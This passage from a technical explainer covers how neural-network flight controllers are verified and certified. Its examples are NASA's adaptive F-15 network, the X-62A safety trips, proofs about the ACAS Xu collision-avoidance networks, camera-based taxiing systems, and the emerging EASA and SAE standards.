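| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. Pilot A's rating for the 0° failure improved from 5 to 3 before he had tried the network, because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, and this left the network little to improve. With only two pilots, it is also hard to separate the network's effect from differences in how they flew.

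The network did help with pitch in some cases. In Pilot A's flight with the −2° failure, the aircraft felt less sluggish, and the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands fell by about 30% near the frequency where the aircraft responded most strongly. Bosworth reported in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation improved the aircraft's stability margins in a separate test, in which NASA made it less stable in pitch.

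The 7s came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of sync with the aircraft's responses and keep the aircraft rocking. To find the cause, the engineers put the recorded weights into a simpler model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. It reduced unwanted pitching, as intended, but also distorted the roll response. Setting the weight to zero fixed the roll response but brought back the unwanted pitching.

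A better solution would have been to change one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to −0.5, which would have restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network never made this change because it had a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored so that it would not keep adapting to noise. The engineers had set the dead zones to 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

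These flights show that an aircraft can keep its tracking error within a bound and still handle poorly. Roll errors were small, as a stability proof would require, but Pilot B still rated the aircraft a 7. Such a proof treats the pilot's commands as an outside signal of limited size, whereas a real pilot reacts to the aircraft's motion and is therefore part of the closed loop. The floating limiter did not prevent the oscillation either, because it was designed to stop commands that push in one direction for too long.

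### From the F-15 to the X-62A

Controllers of this kind did not reach certified airliners. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, presented the available methods as only a partial solution that might help meet future certification requirements. Existing certification ties evidence to a fixed version of the software, but a network that learns in flight has no fixed version. EASA currently plans to exclude learned items from the two highest levels of criticality, which would rule out even a network that had stopped learning if an airliner depended on it to stay under control.

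The F-15's safeguards would also be hard to transfer to airliners. The stabilator jam was simulated, and the conventional controls were a reliable backup. In an airliner with real damage, the backup would have to fly the damaged aircraft, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

More recent flights of learned controllers have relied even more on safeguards outside the network. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments with flight controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI software flew it through fighter manoeuvres on 12 flights in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, ran part of this work with software from four teams, and a safety pilot was on board to take over. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and DARPA says the demonstrations continued in 2024.

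The main protection is a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the computers in 2022 to run machine learning but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that this kept the risk of each test no higher than that of an ordinary F-16 flight.

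Edwards Air Force Base says that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak statistical evidence. Even 12 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22% per flight, and the flights did not all use the same software. The safety case therefore depends on the trips and the pilot, whose reliability does not depend on how the network was trained.

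Both also depend on having enough height to recover, which an airliner about to land does not have. Gray said that after a trip, things still look as if they are going wrong before they slowly improve. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the four software suppliers, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the conditions for breaking off a dogfight. NASA allowed the F-15's network to operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet.

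## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

The weights in the F-15's network changed in flight, so engineers could prove properties only of its learning rule. Verification is simpler for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained a set of small networks to replace its tables, and these networks stay fixed after training, so a computer can prove properties of their outputs.

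The networks are a research prototype. The certified system uses look-up tables, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The system's standard is DO-386, and an agenda from the US standards organisation RTCA (2021) lists its approval as an item for 9 September 2020.

### How dynamic programming fills the table

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which extends the flight paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies rules written by people. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs calculated by computer.

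The horizontal part of ACAS Xu describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance *ρ* to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction *θ* relative to the drone's heading, the intruder's heading *ψ* relative to the drone's, the drone's speed *v*, the intruder's speed *u*, the time *τ* until the two lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. It can give five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

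The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to alerting, strengthening an alert or reversing it. They also need a probability model in which the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the collision.

Suppose a drone is on a collision course with another aircraft. Each second, it can fly on or turn. The chance that the two aircraft drift apart for good is 20% if it flies on and 90% if it turns. A collision has a penalty of 100, and each second of turning has a penalty of 1. With one second left, the expected penalty is 80% of 100, or 80, for flying on and 1 plus 10% of 100, or 11, for turning. Turning is better, so 11 becomes the penalty for still being on a collision course at that moment. With two seconds left, the expected penalty is 80% of 11, or 8.8, for flying on and 1 plus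 10% of 11, or 2.1, for turning.

| Seconds left | Cost of flying on | Cost of turning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 11 | Turn |
| 2 | 8.8 | 2.1 | Turn |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.21 | Turn |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.12 | Fly on |

With four seconds left, waiting has the lower expected penalty, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to turn. The advice to wait is calculated from the penalties and probabilities, not written as a rule, so it is only as good as those inputs.

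The real calculation does this for every combination of the seven quantities and stores a cost for each piece of advice. In flight, imperfect sensors give several likely states, so the system averages the stored costs over those states, weighted by probability, and picks the advice with the lowest average.

### From one table to 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, gave the size of the full horizontal table as hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the costs vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, which left 120 million states with five numbers each, or over 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they wanted something small enough to fit on existing ones, under about 120 megabytes.

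A network can replace the table if it returns nearly the same five numbers for each state, but even small errors can change the advice. If the values for a left turn and a right turn are 10.0 and 10.2, an error of 0.3 is enough to reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that narrowed the gap between the best option and the others. With this penalty, the network gave the same advice as the table in 90–94% of the states where the table advised a turn, compared with 72–74% without the penalty.

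The first network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer, which was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. A later design split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of *τ*. Only one network runs for each state, and this design was slightly faster than the table.

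### Properties as formulas

Each small network has five inputs, all physical quantities, and five outputs, which makes it easy to write down what the network should do. For example, "the intruder is straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles, with no pixels to interpret.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The network outputs a score *s* for each option and advises the option with the lowest score.

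Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict":

One safety property for the ACAS Xu networks covers an intruder that is almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be higher than the lowest of the other four scores. Because the network advises the action with the lowest score, this means it must not advise "clear of conflict".

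Property 8 concerns a drone whose previous advice was a weak left turn and whose vertical separation will last about 100 seconds. The network should either repeat that advice or give the all-clear. The formula limits this to an intruder behind the drone, on its right, flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ *θ* ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ *ψ* ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ *v* ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ *u* ≤ 1200
⇒ *s*(clear) or *s*(weak left) is the lowest score.

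### How Reluplex splits rectifier units

The networks consist of rectifier units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is active) and 0 otherwise (inactive). If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units.

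Reluplex avoids trying them all. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the property's conditions but violates its conclusion. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

*A* = max(0, *x*), *B* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *A* + *B*.

We want to prove that the output *y* is always below 1.5. Bounding each unit separately only shows that *y* is at most 2, because *A* and *B* can each reach 1. So Reluplex looks for an input that makes *y* 1.5 or more.

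It first ignores the link between each unit's input and output, so it can try *x* = 0, *A* = 1.5 and *B* = 0. These values add up correctly, but *A* should be 0 when *x* is 0. It raises *x* to 1.5 to match *A*, but that is outside the allowed range. Moving *x* back to 1 makes *A* equal to 1, so *B* would have to be 0.5 to keep the sum correct. But *B* must be 0 when *x* is 1, and setting it to 0 makes the sum too small.

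After a set number of repairs to the same unit, five in the experiments, Reluplex splits the problem in two. Here it splits on *A*:

- If *A* is active, *x* is at least 0. Then −*x* is at most 0, so *B* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *A* is inactive, *x* is at most 0. Then *A* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every *x* in the range. Splitting on one unit put a new limit on *x*, which fixed the state of the other unit, *B*. The same effect makes the method practical for larger networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the units before the bounds fixed the states of all the rest.

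### What the proofs covered

Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one. Counting each property on each network separately gives 171 checks.

| Property | Networks | Held | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: for such an intruder, "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
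| 3: no "clear" for an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: no "clear" for a slower intruder ahead and flying away | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: correct advice in one region each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: weak left or "clear" after weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 violations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable and faulted the property instead, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. That may be right, but it shows that a proof also depends on people writing the correct property. The violation of property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

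Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the tables and report that several fail there, including some that had held for the networks. The actual conflict is smaller, because the two studies did not always test the same cases. For instance, property 5 fails in the tables when the previous advice was a weak or strong right turn, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested it only for a previous "clear", where it also holds in the tables. The clearest conflict is over property 1, which concerns a score. Boniol and colleagues' method keeps only the final advice, not the scores, so the two tests may not match.

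### Working backwards from a collision

Even a proven property may do little to prevent a collision. In property 3, the aircraft fly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 22 feet. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will still nearly collide even if the network satisfies property 3.

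Whether they miss depends on the advice over the previous minute or so, on how the drone turns, and on how each new position changes the next advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from the near collisions and worked backwards:

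1. Take a small group of near-collision states and one piece of advice that the drone might have been following.
2. Use the equations of motion to calculate where both aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard any state for which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach that near collision. If the aircraft get more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the path is a complete encounter that ends badly.

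The third step works only if there are finitely many states to try. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Their first grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. Rounding changes the system slightly, so they replayed each suspicious path with the original networks.

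They usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone, which starts turning as soon as the system becomes active but can't get out of the way in time. A larger operating range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks turn the drone back into that path and cause a near collision that would not have happened without them.

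Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It covers few real drones, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. They found another failure at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the gaps between checks.

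An earlier closed-loop proof, which took 227 hours of processor time, covered a simplified set of networks with both aircraft at fixed speeds of about 200 feet per second. The standard covers intruders at up to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second), according to Christensen and colleagues, so the proof applies to a very small part of the system's intended use.

### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

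No collision-avoidance system can prevent every collision, because a faster intruder could chase the drone on purpose. Developers therefore also estimate how much a system reduces the risk in ordinary traffic.

They do this with an encounter model, a probability model of how two aircraft fly when they come close. The models updated before ACAS X was developed use nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of a model describes how encounters begin, and another describes how speeds and headings change from moment to moment. Both parts have to preserve the links between quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. Testers can then draw as many new encounters at random from the model as they need.

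The testers simulate the encounters with and without the system. The risk ratio is

probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

Suppose 100,000 encounters produce 400 near collisions without the system and 50 with it. The risk ratio is 50/400, or 0.125. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, which gives the same ratio. If both carry it and follow its advice, the factor is about 62 and the ratio about 0.016.

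But the system could have caused some of those 50 near collisions. If it had prevented 360 of the original 400 and caused 10 others, the ratio would still be 0.125. Bak and Tran make this criticism using their example of the drone that turns back into the intruder's path. Such cases can't be identified from the ratio alone, but testers can find them by comparing each encounter with and without the system.

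Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters and found that the chance of a near collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final ACAS Xu networks. If every encounter counted equally, that is 1,472 near collisions against 1,451, a difference that could well be due to chance. The result supports the claim that the networks were about as safe as the table on average, but not that they were safer. These are probabilities per encounter. Converting them to a risk per flight hour requires knowing how often a drone meets other aircraft, and a model based on today's traffic may not describe where drones will fly.

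Random simulation can easily miss rare failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, drawn evenly from the whole operating range instead of from real traffic. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In 150 million simulations with shrinking separation, no drone in a near collision flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one flying at 964. The backward search does not show how often such an encounter would occur, so developers need both kinds of evidence. They also need flight testing, which ACAS Xu underwent on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014.

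### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a lot since Reluplex. Their developers compare them in a yearly competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The 25 sets of problems still included the ACAS Xu networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and lost nothing if it ran out of time. This scoring makes sense for safety work because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

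The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. It can handle many kinds of network, including the transformers behind chatbots. It can also check Lyapunov functions that are neural networks, which combines formal proof with control theory. A newer version of Reluplex, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), is designed for the convolutional networks common in image processing.

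The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, well below the rough ceiling of a few thousand mentioned earlier. One of the competition's problem sets uses VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of neurons, but that doesn't mean tools can prove properties of it as broad as those for ACAS Xu, which can cover every encounter within a range of distances and speeds. For large networks, NNV, one of the competing tools, can switch to a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

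Rounding in computer arithmetic causes a different problem, which affects small networks too. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program on the aircraft, whose results depend on rounding and the order of operations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex itself but could not guarantee that its proofs were free of them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) fooled every verification tool they tested by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but the result shows that a proof has to cover the arithmetic of the computer that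 will run the network.

ACAS Xu may not need a neural network. Boniol and colleagues compressed its tables into decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store repeated parts only once. Each table takes up 944 megabytes, while its diagram takes up less than 3 and gives exactly the same advice. The networks that replace one table need about 0.5 megabytes, but the five that the researchers sampled matched the table in only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing old networks with a newer table. One remedy is a "safety net", which stores the parts of the table where the network is wrong, but this raises the total to at least 65 megabytes.

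The diagrams can't yet handle several intruders at once, because that requires the scores as well as the final advice. They also need an exact table to compress, and no such table exists for a network that interprets camera images.

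## Cameras that guide aircraft on the runway

TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground, takes in a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. That is 216,000 numbers, compared with five physical quantities for each ACAS Xu network. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its nose points away from that line. An ordinary controller uses the two estimates to steer, which changes the next picture.

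In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures. Its average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

### Why nobody can write down all runway pictures

A proof like those for ACAS Xu would need a formula that is true of every runway image and false of every other image. Shadows, rain, worn paint and skid marks each change thousands of pixels, and no set of limits on individual pixels can separate runway images with these changes from images of grass. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that researchers had no established way to model the range of images a system might receive.

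Dividing the inputs into small regions does not help either. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a smaller network for the same task, which uses grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. Halving each pixel's range once would create 2^128 regions, or about 3 × 10^38, whereas dividing the aircraft's position and heading into 128 slices each creates only 16,384.

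Proofs about small changes to the pixels in one image cover camera noise but not a new skid mark on the runway. Noise alone can still be dangerous, since an earlier search found noise sequences that made the simulated aircraft veer off the runway.

### A proof over generated pictures

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network, called a generator, that draws runway pictures. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all showing one 200-metre stretch of a single runway from the wing of a small Cessna. The generator takes in the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the pictures, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

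Joining the generator to the steering network produces a single network with four inputs, which verification tools can handle. The proof then works as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into the 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
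4. Repeat from those cells.

Each cell is about 17 centimetres wide and covers about half a degree of heading. Suppose the pictures for one cell could cause any steering angle between 2 and 5 degrees. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, the nose would turn by about 2 to 5 degrees in a second, so the proof has to follow every cell in that range. The proof is therefore cautious and may fail to clear a cell that is safe.

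The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have too little room to turn back.

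The proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. To see how much the generator missed, Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how closely it could reproduce each training picture. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle, while another generator left out large parts of the centreline. This test helps compare generators, but it cannot reveal conditions that are also missing from the training pictures. The researchers left other weather and times of day for later work, so the proof does not cover a wet runway at dusk. Even a camera picture of a familiar view usually differs slightly from the nearest generated picture, and the proof does not cover pictures that are merely close.

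### Error statistics in place of the camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and TaxiNet with a record of how often the network is wrong. They sorted headings into three classes and counted the results on their test pictures:

| True heading | Network output: straight | Network output: left | Network output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
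| Left (2,101 pictures) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network is therefore right with a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%. A similar table covers five classes of position. The program PRISM combines these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance of breaking a safety limit within a given number of steps.

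With the published probabilities, when an aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, the network's errors cause a needless right turn 26.6% of the time. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the chance that new errors cause another right turn is 3.7%. That second turn counts as exceeding 35 degrees in the model. The chance of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The same failure to the left is far less likely, because the network recognises left headings much better.

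The 1% figure is a poor prediction for a real aircraft because the model is so coarse that one needless turn changes both the aircraft's position class and its heading class. The method is more useful for comparing designs and finding weak spots, such as the poor results for headings to the right.

The calculation also treats the errors at each step as independent of earlier ones, but real pictures taken moments apart look almost the same. If a shadow made the network output "left" every time, the chance of two wrong turns could approach 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test pictures are representative and that conditions do not drift over time.

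None of the 2,101 left-heading pictures in the table was classified as "right", but by the 3/*n* bound the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out errors that never occurred in the test. The intervals were also slow to compute. The program could not get past four steps in two hours, while the basic calculation covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

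### Monitors with a safe stop

Run-time assurance needs a way to detect trouble and a safe response, but not a description of every possible runway image. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues applied it to taxiing in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), using monitors that can bring the aircraft to a safe stop. Stopping is a much simpler backup than anything available to the F-15 in flight. But it works only if the monitor reacts while there is still room to brake, and an aircraft stopped on an active runway may be in the way of one that is landing.

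Păsăreanu and colleagues give figures for a monitor of this type. It checks the neuron values in three of TaxiNet's last layers for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If it finds such a pattern, it rejects the picture and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system goes to a safe state.

The monitor accepted 82.1% of the test pictures. Among those, the network put the heading in the right class 76% of the time, up from 70% without the monitor. In the example of the two right turns, the monitor reduces the chance from about 1% to 0.4%. This is an improvement, but the monitor still accepts many wrong estimates.

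Fog lasts from one picture to the next, so rejections are not independent. If they were, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. The system would stop far more often than this in bad weather. Stopping may be the right response, but an airport would have to plan for it.

### Learning assurance and the choice of data

All these methods depend on good data, which is a main concern of EASA's learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V shape, in which engineers break requirements into finer detail on the way down and test against them on the way up. EASA's version adds a second descent and climb, making a W. Engineers set requirements for the data, collect and check the pictures, train the network and test it on a development computer. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because differences in arithmetic can change its outputs.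 They also check the data and the learning process independently before testing the whole system.

EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges. Data are complete if they cover all the conditions in the ODD, and representative if those conditions appear in realistic proportions. A dataset can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute TaxiNet's better results on the centreline to training data collected mostly along it. Such data resemble ordinary taxiing but include few examples near the edge, where mistakes are most dangerous. Of 398 test pictures from far left of the line, the network classified only 101 correctly and 152 as on the centreline.

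Engineers can add more edge pictures to the training data, but a test that estimates the failure rate still needs realistic proportions.

Both checks require a clear ODD, which is hard to write when conditions interact. A safe landing speed, for instance, depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the ODD from recorded conditions instead. A new condition is compared with each record and scores 1 if they match exactly, and less the further apart they are. If it scores 0.6 against one record and 0.5 against another, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the combined score is above a chosen threshold.

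This makes the boundary repeatable and easy to check. People must still choose measurable quantities, such as visibility, so the problem of describing pictures remains. Recording a condition shows only that it occurred, so engineers need separate evidence that the network works well in it.

EASA has tried out parts of its guidance on two camera systems, one from Boeing for automatic taxiing and one from the company Daedalean for guiding landings. In both, engineers have to decide how often the network is allowed to be wrong.

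### From a failure target to an error rate per picture

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a performance target for a camera system that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. Pilots also watch for these signs, so a malfunction of the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The network that detects the signs is allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, which Pai halves because an average flight passes two signs. The target is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

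The system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 15.4 metres per second travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 pictures and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

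P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* pictures are misses. For *p* = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the other terms gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, well within the target. The limit is about *p* = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

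An earlier assessment of this system contains an error. It allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections, but by the same formula those values give a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

The network can miss one picture in ten and the system only one sign in 20,000 if the pictures are assumed to be independent, but pictures taken about a tenth of a second apart are not. If all 12 were effectively the same picture, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

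For a less extreme case, suppose glare affects 1% of approaches and makes the network miss the sign in 90% of the pictures from those approaches, while it misses the sign in 9.2% of other pictures. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails on about 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the target.

Pai acknowledges the dependence and argues that the formula is suitable for setting the requirement but not verifying it. Testers therefore have to check complete approaches as well as single pictures. Showing a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would, by the 3/*n* bound, take 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. That is feasible in simulation if the pictures are realistic enough. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely if engineers lower the number of detections needed.

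### Generalisation bounds

A miss rate measured on test pictures is only an estimate of the rate in use. A generalisation bound limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For *n* independent pictures drawn from the conditions of use, a result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a difference larger than *ε* is at most

*δ* = 2 · e^(−2*nε*²), so *n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

Pai chooses *ε* = 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* = 0.001. The top of the fraction is then 7.6 and the bottom is 0.000288, so the test needs 26,393 pictures, more than twice as many as the TaxiNet test set contains. The bound is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about the miss rate. For a rate near 10%, a standard approximation using the normal distribution gives only about 6,800 pictures.

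The formula applies to a network that was fixed before anyone drew the test pictures. It does not apply directly to the training pictures, because training selects a network that does well on those particular pictures. A simple way to allow for this is to make the bound hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are *N* of them, the requirement becomes

*n* ≥ ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

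A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the bound requires 77 billion pictures. With 26,393 training pictures, the bound guarantees only that the error rates in training and in use differ by no more than about 20, which is useless because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

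The bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including a huge number that training would never produce. A large network may still do well on new pictures, but this bound cannot show it. Engineers must therefore rely on test pictures kept out of training. If they keep adjusting the network in response to the test results, those pictures gradually become part of the training and the simple formula no longer applies.

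### What the rules allow

Current aviation standards are written for systems that people design from requirements. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, engineers break the aircraft's functions into requirements for each part. DO-178C covers the software, with levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A higher level requires more rigorous work, but DO-178C sets no failure probability for software. Pai therefore departs from normal practice by treating a network's mistakes like the random failures of a hardware part.

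Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a network could meet DO-178C at Level D, which covers minor failures. They treat the trained network as detailed, low-level requirements, which Level D does not require engineers to trace or review. Engineers would still test the network against its high-level requirements. The argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it relies on how little Level D requires, so it does not apply at higher levels.

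The draft standard ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, is meant to fill the gap. EUROCAE and the industry body SAE have been writing it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, at Level C or below. A camera system that an aircraft could not land safely without would probably fall outside that limit. In August 2025 the plan was to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

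In Europe, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb reports that a second proposal will adapt these requirements to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal is in force.

The June 2026 draft of EASA's concept paper, Issue 03, also covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention, which EASA (2026) calls Level 3. EASA's levels describe the role of people and are separate from the software levels A to E. Landing guidance that only informs a pilot would fit Level 1, and automatic taxiing under a pilot's supervision would fit Level 2. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August. The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects until binding rules exist.

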